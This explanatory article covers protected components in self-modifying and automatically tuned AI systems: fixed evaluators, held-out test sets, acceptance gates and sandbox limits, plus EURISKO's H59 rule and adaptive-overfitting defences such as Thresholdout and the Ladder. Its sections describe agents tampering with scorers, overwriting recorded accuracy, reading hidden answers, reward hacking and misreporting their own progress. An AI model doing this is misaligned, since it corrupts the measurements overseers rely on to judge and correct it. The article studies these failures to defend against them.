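# Protected components in self-modifying and automatically tuned AI systems

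## What is kept fixed in an automated improvement loop, and why

An improvement loop repeatedly proposes a change to a system, scores the result, and keeps or rejects the change. Language models have expanded what these loops can change, because a model that writes code can propose changes to anything stored as text, including training scripts, instructions, an AI agent's tools, and even the agent's own source code. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) collected 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 on AI systems that take part in their own improvement. Three quarters of the papers dated from 2026, though the search favoured recent work.

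People who build automated improvement loops usually protect some parts of the system from the loop. A protected component influences or checks the loop, but the loop may not change it, read it or train against it. Typical examples are the test data, the scoring code, the safety checks and the rule for deciding which changes to keep.

### The parts of the loop

Suppose a team wants a classifier that tells diseased leaves from healthy ones in photographs. An agent, here a language model that can edit files and run commands, rewrites `train.py`, the script that trains the classifier. A second script, `score.py`, runs the trained classifier on 1,000 photographs and reports its accuracy, the share it gets right. A third, `gate.py`, keeps the edit if the accuracy is higher than the best so far. The agent then edits `train.py` again, and the process repeats.

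The agent is the proposer, the part of the loop that suggests changes. The file it may rewrite is the editable region. `score.py` is the evaluator, and the 1,000 photographs are the held-out set, which the team keeps from the proposer so that it measures performance on unseen cases. A plant pathologist labelled each photograph, and those labels are the ground truth, the answers counted as correct in scoring. `gate.py` is the acceptance gate. All of this runs in a sandbox, a closed environment with no network access.

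| Part | Role | May the agent change it? | May the agent read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `train.py` | editable region | yes | yes |
| training photographs and labels | input | no | yes |
| `score.py` | evaluator | no | preferably not |
| test photographs and labels | held-out set, ground truth | no | no |
| `gate.py` | acceptance gate | no | yes |
| sandbox settings | safety constraint | no | yes |

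Working systems make the same division under other names. The research agent in *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) has a "kernel" that it cannot write to and a "genome" that it can. The genome contains prompts, tools and the agent's notes to itself, while the kernel contains the scorers, private test data, the gate and the budget. Ganesan puts anything the agent might legitimately want to change in the genome and keeps out anything that would let it change its own grade.

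Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, write the division as a formula. They consider a loop that rewrites an agent's harness, meaning the software around a language model that manages its memory, its tools and its stopping rules. Slightly simplified, the loop seeks

$$\max_{h}\ \mathbb{E}[R(\tau)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C(\tau)] \le B, \quad G(h, h_0) = 1.$$

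Here the loop chooses only the harness $h$. $\tau$ is the record of one attempt at a task. $R$ is 1 if the attempt passes and 0 if it fails, as judged by a verifier that the agent cannot write to. $C$ is the number of tokens (the units of text that a model processes) the attempt uses, and $B$ is the limit on $C$. The gate $G$ equals 1 only if the new code actually runs and the candidate does no worse than the starting harness $h_0$ on a separate set of validation tasks.

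Apart from preventing cheating, keeping the rest of the loop fixed makes it possible to tell what caused a change in score. If the team swapped in easier photographs between the tenth and eleventh rounds, accuracy might rise from 81 to 84 per cent with no change in the classifier. This is evaluator drift, a change in scores that comes from the evaluator rather than the system. *Self-Harness* (2026) holds the model, the evaluator and the benchmark procedure constant so that any gain must come from the edited harness.

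*When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) tested a loop in which the agent, rather than an outside scorer, judged whether its edits helped. The agent claimed an improvement in every cycle, so a gate that relied on its reports accepted everything. The problem is older than language models. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), EURISKO, a self-modifying program of the early 1980s, relied heavily on its user as the outside judge.

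### Why the pressure falls on the score

The team wants a classifier that works on leaves in a field, but nothing in the loop represents that aim. `gate.py` compares two numbers, so it treats two edits that both yield 84.1 per cent the same, even if with one the classifier learned to recognise leaf spots and with the other it learned to associate disease with the grey table on which the pathologist photographed sick leaves. Over many rounds, the loop accumulates edits that raise the number, whether or not they help the classifier work in a field.

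The economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem in a 1975 remark about monetary policy. He said a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*). The familiar version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with this later reformulation and Marilyn Strathern with popularizing it.

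*Embedded Agency* (2019) summarises Manheim and Garrabrant's account of at least four ways in which optimising a measure can fail to achieve the goal. In the regressional kind, the measure is the goal plus some error, so picking the highest score partly selects for large error. In the extremal kind, optimisation pushes the system into a range where the measure and the goal are no longer correlated. The causal kind arises when a feature accompanies quality without causing it. For example, long answers may tend to be good, but making an answer longer does not make it good. In the adversarial kind, the system being optimised manipulates the measure.

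The harm from optimising a measure depends on how far the measure can diverge from the goal. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the gap's distribution, that is, on how often very large gaps occur. Under what they call the weak form of the law, further optimisation of the measure does nothing for the goal. Under the strong form it damages the goal, and long tails make this result more likely. An agent that can edit `score.py` could make it print 100 per cent for a worthless classifier, which is about as large a gap as the example allows. Removing write access prevents that edit, but smaller gaps, such as the grey table, remain.

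Adversarial gaming, in which a model manipulates its score on purpose, was until recently only a forecast. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) left it out because the models in its experiments were too weak to do this, but warned that later models might be able to. In Ganesan's fourteen research problems of October 2026, agents gamed lenient scorers four times, usually within a single round.

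### Three routes to a false gain, and a fourth kind of protection

**Changing the scorer.** The agent edits `score.py` to skip photographs the classifier tends to misclassify, so accuracy rises although the classifier hasn't changed. This is evaluator tampering. The agent can also do it without editing the scoring script, if `gate.py` reads the accuracy from a results file that `train.py` can overwrite. Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, give the example of a mostly harmless change that includes two lines replacing the recorded accuracy with 1.0. They count five places where an edit can corrupt a loop: running a candidate, scoring it, choosing among candidates, recording results, and passing material to later rounds. In mathematics, where the scorer may be a proof checker, *L3M* (2026) points out that an agent can pass by weakening the theorem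 statement or adding an assumption.

Wang and colleagues also had a language model audit the published runs of five systems. It flagged tampering in 18 per cent of rounds in the least affected system and 85 per cent in the most affected. These rates are rough. When tested on edits the researchers had planted, the auditor detected about 75 per cent of the bad ones and wrongly flagged about 6 per cent of the harmless ones. Because one round can contain many edits, false alarms could inflate the count of affected rounds. The definition of tampering is also broad, covering mislabelled records as well as altered scores. Even so, auditor error alone would not easily explain rates this high.

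The matching protection is to deny the agent write access to the scorer and to everything between the scorer and the gate. Ganesan's kernel rejects any edit that changes even one byte of its files, scores each solution in a separate sandbox, and keeps its own record of what the agent ran. Telling the agent to leave the files alone is much weaker protection. Shah and Kathrotia had a loop write its lessons down as text rules, the first of which forbade the agent to finish with an empty or untested answer. On tasks from an unfamiliar code repository, the share of runs that ended unchecked then rose from 15 to 30 per cent (from three runs in twenty to six). The sample is small, but the rule did not stop the behaviour. A later version used code to block the agent from finishing this way, and the share fell to zero.

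**Obtaining the answers.** Even if `score.py` is intact, an agent that can open the file of labels can write a classifier that looks up each test photograph in a table, and the scorer will correctly report 100 per cent. This is called leakage, which means that held-out items or answers reach the proposer or the training process. Leakage is often indirect. Shah and Kathrotia cite work in which coding agents, asked to repair a bug, searched the project's version history and found the repair that a human had already made. The protection is to deny read access. For coding tasks, this means deleting the version history and cutting the network connection. For the leaf classifier, it means that `score.py` passes photographs to the classifier one at a time and the labels stay in a process that the classifier's code cannot reach.

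**Selecting lucky results.** This route needs no breach. Suppose the agent makes a hundred edits, none of which helps. True accuracy stays at 80 per cent, but each retrained classifier misclassifies different leaves. If the errors are independent, the scores on 1,000 photographs scatter around 80 with a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points, and the best of the hundred will probably be near 83. The gate keeps that edit, but its score falls back to 80 on fresh photographs. This effect is regressional Goodhart. An agent that also sees each score can steer towards edits that suit these particular photographs. Fitting a held-out set through repeated use of its scores in this way is called adaptive overfitting.

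Locking files doesn't prevent this leak, because the score reveals the information. The gate can instead reveal less information or make it less precise. It can require a gain larger than random variation would produce, answer only "accepted" or "rejected", add random noise to the reported score, or limit how often anyone may consult the test set. A second test set can also be used to check results on the first. *Regimes* (2026) describes a gate with four stages: checks on the code without running it, a trial run in a sandbox, a score on the examples that prompted the edit, and a score on held-out examples.

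Ganesan's gate rejects a candidate whose score falls by more than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. This tolerance keeps good edits from being rejected over small chance drops, but it doesn't screen out bad edits that score well by chance. A separate rule sends any gain above 0.3 to a human, on the reasonable assumption that a gain that large is more likely to be an error than a real improvement. In Shah and Kathrotia's experiment, the gate rejected an edit that raised the agent's limit from 12 steps to 18, because success improved on the development tasks but dropped on the validation tasks, and the cost exceeded its cap. The validation set had only eight tasks, so a single task changes the score by 12.5 points, and the drop by itself would have been weak evidence.

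**Keeping a signal out of training.** The three protections so far assume that an unaltered scorer measures the right thing, but sometimes it does not. In one of Ganesan's problems, the goal was to build the smallest neural network that can add ten-digit numbers, and networks with fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) scored better. Within two and a half minutes, an agent reduced the count to one parameter by rewriting four others as constants in the program, where the scorer did not count them. The agent had not changed any protected files or read any hidden answers. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well without achieving what the score was meant to measure.

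The fourth protection is to keep a monitor's verdict out of the training objective, even where nobody could tamper with the monitor. The monitor might be a second model that reads each edit to `train.py` and flags the ones that look like tricks. The team can send those flags to a person or use them as a penalty when it trains the agent. If it uses them as a penalty, the monitor becomes part of the score and Goodhart's law applies to it as well, because training rewards clean edits and undetected tricks equally. Chen and colleagues summarise the 2022 scaling-law work in terms of Goodhart's law, with true quality first rising and then falling as optimisation against a learned score continues. A milder form of the same pressure remains if the gate rejects flagged edits and the agent retries until one gets through.

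### Protecting a measure and protecting a constraint

The sandbox settings in the example are off limits for a different reason. Suppose the agent switches the network on, downloads 50,000 labelled leaf photographs, none of them from the test set, and trains on them. Accuracy rises to 90 per cent, and the classifier also does better in the field. A flawless evaluator would accept the edit. The team still objects, because it did not want a program that accesses the internet on its own initiative.

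Protecting an evaluator lets people know whether a system improved, while protecting a safety constraint limits what the system may become, whether or not the change is an improvement. In Shah and Kathrotia's formula, $R$ is maximised subject to the cap $B$, which must hold however high $R$ is. A permission limit is a condition like $B$. Evaluators and safety constraints also need different kinds of protection. Test labels must be hidden from the agent, because reading them invalidates the test, but an agent that reads "network off" learns nothing it can exploit as long as the setting is enforced. If `score.py` turns out to be faulty, the team can fix it and rescore the old candidates, but if the network was open for a night, the team can't recall any data that was sent out.

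Writers on the subject often treat protecting measurements and limiting permissions as one problem. Shah and Kathrotia's central rule is that an editable harness must never control its own permission boundaries, grading or audit logs, and they add that an edited harness should never have wider access than its parent. Wang and colleagues instead list the validity of measurements and the limits of authorisation as separate obligations. Ren and colleagues formally describe an agent as a model plus a scaffold, their word for the harness, and include safety constraints in the scaffold's control logic. A loop allowed to rewrite the whole scaffold could therefore rewrite those constraints, unless someone explicitly excludes them.

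Some components, such as safety tests, produce a score that developers also use as a limit. If the leaf team ran a test to see whether the classifier's code contacts outside servers, the agent should be unable to change or read the test. If the agent could read it, it could write code that detects the test and contacts no servers while the test runs.

### What a fixed part costs

The loop cannot improve or repair the components it cannot change. If the pathologist mislabelled 30 of the 1,000 leaves, a perfect classifier scores 97 per cent, and the gate will select a worse one that reproduces enough of the mistakes. Ganesan describes a run in which an agent wrote a scorer with the scale reversed, so that worse solutions got higher scores, and the kernel then froze that scorer. Three layers of checks had tested whether the scorer accepted valid solutions and rejected invalid ones, but not whether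 it ranked solutions in the right order.

The same project shows the drawback of fixing a component that would be useful to change. The kernel held a fixed menu of search strategies, which the loop could choose from but not add to. One strategy produced all the gains over the first 16 runs. The operator eventually rewrote the menus for mathematics and machine learning by hand, and the first mathematics session afterwards improved on a published record in quantum computing. One person ran the project without controlled comparisons, so the new menu may not fully explain that result, but the loop could not have made the change itself.

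Restricting feedback can also hinder improvement. According to Shah and Kathrotia, a proposer that receives only scores tends to stall near its starting point, while one that can search full records of past attempts finds recurring faults. A common compromise is to show the proposer everything from the development tasks and nothing from the held-out ones. Shah and Kathrotia's comparison suggests that a gate need not reduce performance much. The gated loop solved 16 of 40 held-out tasks, while an ungated rewrite solved 17 and used nearly ten times as many tokens per task.

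In principle, a loop can do without fixed parts. Ren and colleagues describe the Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003 that may rewrite any part of itself, including its proof checker, once it has proved that the rewrite will raise its expected future reward. Practical loops have no such proofs and rely on a fixed evaluator instead, which exposes them to what Chen and colleagues call frame lock-in. Even with a reliable scorer, sound data and steady gains, a loop may keep optimizing for a goal that is no longer worthwhile. The leaf team, for example, might learn that growers can already see which leaves are sick and need to know which disease they have. Accuracy at telling healthy leaves from diseased ones would keep rising, and none of the loop's metrics would reveal the problem.

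## The EURISKO program and its protected code

In the early 1980s Douglas Lenat, an assistant professor at Stanford, had to prevent his program EURISKO from modifying part of its own code. He had begun EURISKO in 1976 as the successor to AM, which explored elementary mathematics with several hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb. AM did well at first, but according to *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984), the share of good concepts among its results fell from 62.5 per cent to under 10 per cent. Lenat had written AM's heuristics for sets, and AM could not rewrite them when it moved on to numbers.

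EURISKO was meant to overcome this by letting heuristics work on other heuristics. Haase, who rebuilt the program at MIT as Cyrano, gave a general argument for this design in *Discovery Systems* (1986). As a discovery program adds concepts, the search procedure that suited the old ones works less and less well. The program must eventually revise the procedure too, because a fixed set of rules would bring back AM's problem.

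### Rules that could change other rules

EURISKO stored what it knew in "units", records with named slots. Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) prints the unit for an energy gun, a weapon in a war game. One slot gives the gun's type, and another gives its Worth, a number from 0 to 1000. The gun's Worth started at 500 and fell to 100 as simulated battles showed that ships could carry enough armour to make it harmless. The MyCreator slot names whoever typed the unit in or, if the program made the unit, the heuristic responsible.

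Heuristics were also units, each with a Worth and a creator, and any heuristic could examine, copy, alter or delete another. The program could also modify the units that made up its main control loop, which picked a task, carried it out and reviewed the result. Greiner (1981), in *Overview of EURISKO*, wrote that essentially everything in the system was explicit and easy to change, though people still made almost all the significant changes at that stage. The rules were therefore both the proposer in the improvement loop and part of its editable region, which also included most of the machinery that scored them.

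Other things being equal, EURISKO gave preference to rules with higher Worth when choosing which to run. In Lenat's (1981) log of a run on 20 March, one rule set the priority of the tasks it proposed by averaging its own Worth with that of the concept involved. Another, labelled "Kill a concept that leads to lots of garbage", looked up the creators of new units and deleted any creator whose Worth had fallen to 175 or below.

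EURISKO often dealt with bad rules by itself. In one run it changed an AND to an OR in the conditions of a heuristic called H12. The altered copy met its conditions for relevance far more often than the original but was not useful any more often. EURISKO detected this and deleted the copy. It then wrote several new rules that would have prevented the mistake, one of which said never to replace AND by OR in a heuristic's conditions. EURISKO treated most of these new rules as likely to be wrong, so it followed each only some of the time and recorded the results. Two of them, one in a modified form, became permanent.

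### H59

All of this depended on accurate records of which rule had produced what. One of the first heuristics that EURISKO generated, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999. Lenat and his colleagues excitedly examined it, but could not see what it did so well until they monitored it as it ran.

When a rule produced a conjecture, EURISKO recorded the rule as the conjecture's discoverer and gave the conjecture a worth of its own. When a conjecture had high worth, the rule H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. EURISKO then credited H59 with a share in the discovery, and H59's worth rose. Johnson, who interviewed Lenat, says the rule wrote its name into the MyCreator slots of the most valuable new concepts and performed no useful function.

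An extra name would not have looked suspicious, because many tasks in the March 1981 log are credited to two rules. H59 also had an advantage over the rules that produced the conjectures. Their reputations depended on their failures as well as their successes, whereas H59 added its name only to conjectures that already had a high rating.

H59 tampered with the evaluator by falsifying the records that went into the scoring formula, while leaving the formula itself alone. This could have happened without the program having a plan. EURISKO made new rules by varying old ones and favoured those with high Worth, and a rule credited with good conjectures scored well whether or not it had made them. The tampering was hard to spot from the scores because a brilliant new heuristic would also have had a Worth of 999.

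### Why a safeguard inside the editable code was no answer

Lenat reports that this kind of cheating was "particularly difficult to prevent". EURISKO could have checked that any rule listed as a discoverer had actually run when the conjecture was made, but the rules had full access to EURISKO's code, which would include the check. A later rule could delete the check, add an exception for itself, or alter the record of which rules had run. Such a rule could arise by chance, and if it disabled the check, it would gain Worth as H59 had, so EURISKO would favour it too. Rules could disable a second check guarding the first in the same way.

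EURISKO sometimes damaged the code it ran on. Lenat gave it units describing functions of Lisp, the language he had written it in, and it derived on its own the concept of an atom, one of Lisp's basic elements. It could then wreck its own environment by overwriting data attached to atoms, which Lenat found hard to stop.

Douglas Lenat eventually dealt with H59 by adding a small "meta-level" of protected code that the rest of the system could not modify. Rules could still vary and compete, but they could no longer gain by disabling a safeguard in that layer. Current agents that edit their own code, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents, raise the same problem.

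The remedy went against Lenat's design, which deliberately drew no line between rules and rules about rules because he thought a category was worth having only if it brought some advantage. Protecting the meta-level probably did little to limit EURISKO at the time. Lenat had made the control code editable so that the program could improve it, but he says its attempts "always resulted in bugs". Most of its changes to its other code were useless or harmful, though some made it faster. A fixed layer would have limited a more capable program more, especially if the layer included the control loop.

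### The rule that deleted itself

Lenat describes a second bug, which he calls stranger. During an experiment by EURISKO that he calls "ill-advised", the program produced a heuristic to eliminate all machine-made heuristics because they were terrible. This heuristic was itself machine-made, and EURISKO happened to pick it as one of the first to delete.

People on the project had foreseen something similar. *EURISKO and RLL paragraphs for NLM cannibalization* (1980), a short project note, gives the example of a rule that destroys any unit requiring too many running statistics, and points out that the rule might eventually apply to itself. Later retellings made the story neater. Forsyth (1984), in *The Expert Systems Phenomenon*, says that EURISKO had noticed that human rules tended to be better than its own, and that the offending rule was the very first to be removed. Lenat's paper gives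 no such motive, and its phrase "one of the first" allows that other rules were removed earlier.

The deletion rule would delete itself if applied consistently, and could then do no more harm. It was also easier to notice, since rules were disappearing. H59, by contrast, gained Worth each time it acted, which made EURISKO more likely to run it again and moved it further from the level at which rules were deleted. Without intervention, EURISKO would have kept H59 indefinitely.

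Still, the order of deletion was luck. Had the rule been last on its own list, it would have removed every other machine-made heuristic first. Lenat could have started again from the human-written ones, but he would have lost computing time. In mathematics, the program had run for about 500 hours to produce 11 valuable new heuristics. A cap on how many rules the program could delete in one run would have limited the damage, provided that the cap was in protected code. Such a cap would be a safety constraint, unlike the wall against H59, which protected a measurement.

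### Loopholes in the naval game

EURISKO's best-known success also came from exploiting a scoring system, but this time that was the goal. Lenat entered it in a tournament of the war game Traveller, in which each player designs a fleet of spaceships on a budget of a trillion credits. More than a hundred pages of rules set the costs and trade-offs, and the designs decide most battles. Lenat typed in 146 units describing the game. EURISKO then designed fleets, simulated battles between them and turned the differences between winners and losers into new design rules. This took 1,300 hours of computing and, by Johnson's account, some 10,000 battles.

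Most entrants brought about 20 large ships, each with one enormous gun. EURISKO's fleet had 96, mostly slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. Some of its features made sense only under the game's rules. A hit on a ship's crew cut their number to the next lower power of ten (from 370 to 100, for example). EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit still left enough crew to run the ship. It also included a tiny, agile ship that almost no enemy weapon could hit. The rules allowed a player to withdraw damaged ships and repair them, so if the battle went badly, this ship could hold the front alone while the others recovered. In the 1981 final, Lenat explained this to his opponent, who did a few calculations and surrendered.

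Lenat acknowledges that these were loopholes with little bearing on real naval design, but says this was not a failing because the goal was to win the tournament. No one had altered a score, and the ship with 101 crew survived its first hit under the published rules.

Protecting the simulator's code from EURISKO would not have changed the result, because the loopholes were in the rules, which the simulator applied correctly. If the aim had been to design real warships, the same fleets would have been a case of reward hacking, and the remedy would have been to correct the rules. The tournament's organisers did correct them for 1982. Among other changes, they banned repairs, which made the unhittable ship nearly worthless. The new rules also had loopholes, and EURISKO won again with a fleet that was mostly fast and completely unarmoured. The organisers then told Lenat that they would end the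 tournaments if he entered and won a third time, and he withdrew.

The game also provided a test outside the program, which H59 never faced. Lenat had entered the rules of the game as units, so EURISKO could in principle have changed them, for instance by making enemy ships weaker in its simulations. It would then have won more battles overnight but lost at the tournament, where the real rules applied. Only Lenat provided a comparable check on a heuristic's Worth. After every 12 hours or so of machine time, he went through the results, removed heuristics he thought invalid and rewarded those he "understood and liked". He credited himself with about 60 per cent of the 1981 win and the program with 40 per cent. People, rather than a check in the code, also exposed H59 when they looked closely at a suspiciously good rule.

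### What Lenat did not report

Lenat describes the protected layer in a single sentence. He does not say which functions it contained, or how he enforced the protection in a system where rules could reach all the code. The choice of functions matters because protecting only the formula that computed Worth would not have stopped H59, which could have kept adding its name to the records the formula used. The protected code would have had to write the lists of discoverers itself or compare them with a log that the rules could not alter.

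Lenat also reports no tests of the protected layer, such as attempts to defeat it, and does not say whether rules like H59 appeared again or whether the program made fewer discoveries afterwards. The episode is therefore weak evidence that the remedy worked. It is still good evidence that a program can inflate its own scores in this way, since Lenat explains the mechanism and had no obvious reason to invent an embarrassing bug.

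For decades, outsiders could not check accounts of EURISKO against its source code, because Lenat kept the code largely to himself. In *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, White_Flame describes finding it in a public archive of Stanford files in November 2023, after Lenat's death had ended the password protection on his directories. seveno4's code repository, *EURISKO*, now gives instructions for running the program on a revived version of its original Lisp system.

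The code may show what the protected layer contained, if it comes from a late enough version. The log of March 1981 suggests that EURISKO's rules could still change scores then. While making variants of a unit called Abbrev, the rules changed its Worth slot from 300 to 26 in one variant and to 283 in another. Lenat ran the later naval work on Xerox machines, and the version with the protected layer may never have been among his Stanford files.

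## Held-out test sets that wear out through repeated use

EURISKO's rule H59 raised its score by writing to records that Lenat later had to protect. Adaptive overfitting can occur even when such records are protected, because the scores reveal a little about the test items.

Some of the damage comes from luck, as with the leaf team's hundred useless edits. Suppose 1,000 candidate programs each answer 1,000 yes/no questions by tossing a coin. Every candidate has a true accuracy of 50 per cent, and its score has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or about 1.6 percentage points. The highest of 1,000 independent draws from a bell curve is on average about 3.2 standard errors above the centre, so the best score should be near 55 per cent.

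Inflation of this kind grows slowly with the number of candidates. If the team fixes all the candidates before seeing any score, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that any of $k$ scores on $n$ items is off by more than $\varepsilon$ to $2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$. With 1,000 items, all the scores are within 7.3 points of the truth with 95 per cent probability for 1,000 candidates, and within 9.4 points for a million.

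The inequality no longer applies once scores influence later candidates. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a simple way to exploit this. A participant submits 1,000 random answer sheets, discards those that score below 50 per cent, and takes a majority vote of the rest on each question. The remaining sheets are right about 51.3 per cent of the time on this test, and the vote combines their small advantages. The combined sheet scores about 71 per cent on the 1,000 test questions and 50 per cent on any others. This one further submission gains 21 points, compared with 5 for picking the best of the random sheets. Blum and Hardt prove that the inflation from this attack grows at least in proportion to $\sqrt{k/n}$, whereas the inflation from picking the best random sheet grows only with $\sqrt{\log k / n}$.

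Ordinary analysis can have the same effect. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst with 10,000 training records, 10,000 held-out records and 10,000 attributes per record, all random and unrelated to the labels. The analyst kept attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then built a classifier from the best 500. It scored over 63 per cent on the held-out records, although no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50 per cent. The analyst used the held-out set at only two stages, first to check the attributes and then to score the classifier.

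### Thresholdout

Dwork and colleagues proposed an algorithm, Thresholdout, that stands between the analyst and the held-out set. The analyst may examine the training set freely but may only ask about the held-out set through queries. A query assigns each item a value from 0 to 1, for example 1 if a classifier labels the item correctly and 0 if it does not, so that the average is the classifier's accuracy. The operator chooses a threshold $T$, a noise level and a budget $B$. For each query, the algorithm then does the following:

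1. It computes the query's average on the training set and on the held-out set.
2. If the two averages differ by no more than $T$ plus some random noise, it reports the training average.
3. If they differ by more, it reports the held-out average with random noise added, draws new noise for the threshold and reduces $B$ by one.
4. Once $B$ reaches zero, it stops answering.

An analyst whose results hold up learns only that the held-out set agrees with the training set. The analyst learns more about the held-out set after overfitting, and each such case counts against the budget.

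The guarantee covers $m$ queries, each of which may depend on all earlier answers. With probability at least $1-\beta$, every answer is within $\tau$ of the true average in the population, as long as fewer than $B$ queries have overfitted the training set by more than $\tau/2$. The held-out set must contain at least

$$n = O\!\left(\frac{\ln(m/\beta)}{\tau^2}\right)\cdot \min\left\{B,\ \sqrt{B\,\ln(\ln(m/\beta)/\tau)}\right\}$$

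items. The first factor is roughly what $m$ queries fixed in advance would need, and the second is the extra cost of letting queries depend on earlier answers. The proof assumes that the held-out items are independent draws from the population of interest, and that the analyst has no other access to them.

The constants in this formula are large. For 1,000 queries, a budget of 10, an error of 5 points and 95 per cent confidence, the theorem requires about 70 million held-out items. Dwork and colleagues describe the proof's settings as "not intended for direct application". In their simulation they used a threshold of 0.04 and much less noise than the proof requires, and Thresholdout still prevented the false 63 per cent result. When they gave 20 of the attributes a weak but real connection to the label, the analyst still found a good classifier.

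Thresholdout also works less well for models that are much more accurate on their training data than on new data. A modern neural network often labels nearly all its training photographs correctly but only 80 per cent of new ones. That gap would exceed the threshold, so every query about such a network would use up budget, even if the network was a real improvement. The theorem does not require the comparison figure to come from the training data, so the team could instead use accuracy on a second, less protected set of photographs, which would usually be closer to the held-out figure.

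### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed their algorithm for machine-learning competitions such as those the company Kaggle hosts. Participants submit predictions and see a score on a public leaderboard, which many then use to guide their next attempt. Kaggle limited how often they could submit and based the final ranking on a separate part of the test data, which protected that ranking but not the public leaderboard.

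The Ladder keeps track of the lowest error rate so far and a step size $\eta$. For each submission:

1. It computes the error rate on the leaderboard's test items.
2. If this is lower than the displayed rate by more than $\eta$, it displays the new rate, rounded to the nearest multiple of $\eta$.
3. Otherwise, it displays the old rate again.

A participant whose submission is slightly better or much worse sees the same score as before. This defeats the majority-vote attack, since most random answer sheets receive no usable score.

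Suppose participants submit classifiers $f_1,\dots,f_k$, let $R(f_i)$ be the true error rate of $f_i$, and let $R_t$ be the rate on display after $t$ submissions. With a suitable step size, the Ladder satisfies, with high probability,

$$\max_{t \le k}\ \left|\min_{i \le t} R(f_i) - R_t\right| \le O\!\left(\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}\right).$$

The proof bounds the number of possible feedback histories. The displayed error rate is between 0 and 1, so it can fall by $\eta$ at most about $1/\eta$ times. A complete record of the feedback needs only the rounds in which the display changed and the new values. A participant who follows a fixed strategy can therefore reach only a limited number of different classifiers, and Hoeffding's inequality applies to all of them together.

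The result holds for any strategy, but it assumes independent test items and concerns only the best submission so far. The Ladder gives no estimate for the others. Blum and Hardt point out that this narrower aim makes the result possible, because under standard cryptographic assumptions no efficient algorithm can accurately estimate every submission in a long adaptive series. For an error of 5 points over 1,000 submissions, the theorem requires roughly 350,000 test items, far more than the leaf team has.

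For practical use, Blum and Hardt replaced the fixed step with a significance test. The new submission must beat the old one by more than the standard error of the difference between them, measured item by item. In the coin-tossing example this is about 2.2 points, so the displayed score would change only a few times in 1,000 submissions. The score could still settle on a lucky 54, because the Ladder limits what participants can build from the scores but doesn't remove the luck in the best one. In a simulated majority-vote attack on 4,000 labels, the Ladder's bias stayed within what luck alone would produce, while Kaggle's method became steadily less accurate. Rerunning 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle photography contest through the Ladder left the rankings almost unchanged. That contest had seen little overfitting, so the result is better evidence that the Ladder does little harm than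 that it helps.

The Ladder also assumes that each participant has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the required number of test items grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. A loop that runs 20 agents in parallel, each with its own running best score, would have the same weakness if the agents shared their results.

### The rebuilt image tests

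By the late 2010s, researchers had spent almost ten years tuning image classifiers against the same two public test sets, CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten categories) and ImageNet (larger pictures in a thousand). Theory suggested that many of the reported gains might come from adaptive overfitting, in which repeated use of a test set fits classifiers to its particular images. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues checked this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) by building new test sets from the original image sources, following the original labelling instructions as closely as they could. They then ran old and new classifiers on these new sets.

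Every classifier did worse on the new test sets, losing 3 to 15 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. The new ImageNet set had 10,000 images, so chance could explain only about 1 point of the drop there.

The pattern of the accuracy drops was nevertheless evidence against adaptive overfitting. If researchers had been fitting the old test items, the newest classifiers should have lost the most accuracy, because they came after the most tuning, but they lost the least. The best CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4 to 95.5 per cent, while a much older type of model fell from 85.6 to 73.1. The models' ranking also barely changed. Each point gained on the old test set corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 on the new ImageNet set, so the gains reflected real progress.

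Recht and colleagues attributed most of the drop to slightly harder pictures. To build their ImageNet test set, they had asked online workers which images showed a given object. Accuracy was 2 points higher than on the original test when they used only the images that workers selected most often, and 12 points lower when they matched the selection rates of the original images. Both sets were correctly labelled, so a small difference in how people choose pictures could change accuracy by more than years of progress had.

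The experiment could not rule out overfitting that lowered every classifier's accuracy by the same amount. Testing for that requires fresh items from exactly the same source as the old ones, which Kaggle's organisers had. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) describes a follow-up study that used such items from a hundred Kaggle competitions and found little overfitting. In *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025), researchers recall being "deeply surprised" by these results.

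### Do the image results apply to agents?

Recht and colleagues offered two possible reasons why so much reuse had done so little damage, but their data did not support one over the other. Researchers may unknowingly follow something like the Ladder by building only on results that clearly beat the previous best. Or the classifiers they tested may have been too similar to one another for any of them to overfit the test set.

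An agent loop can lack both protections. If the gate accepts any rise in the score, the loop builds on changes that a human researcher might dismiss as noise. An agent that writes its own code may also try a wider range of models than people did with standard training methods. Autoresearch, for instance, lets an agent repeatedly edit a training script to improve one validation score, measured on data set aside for comparing candidates.

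The size of the test matters even more. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, while agent loops often use a few dozen tasks because each one is slow or expensive to run. A score based on 40 tasks has a standard error about 16 times that of a score based on 10,000, so luck inflates the best score about 16 times as much over the same number of trials.

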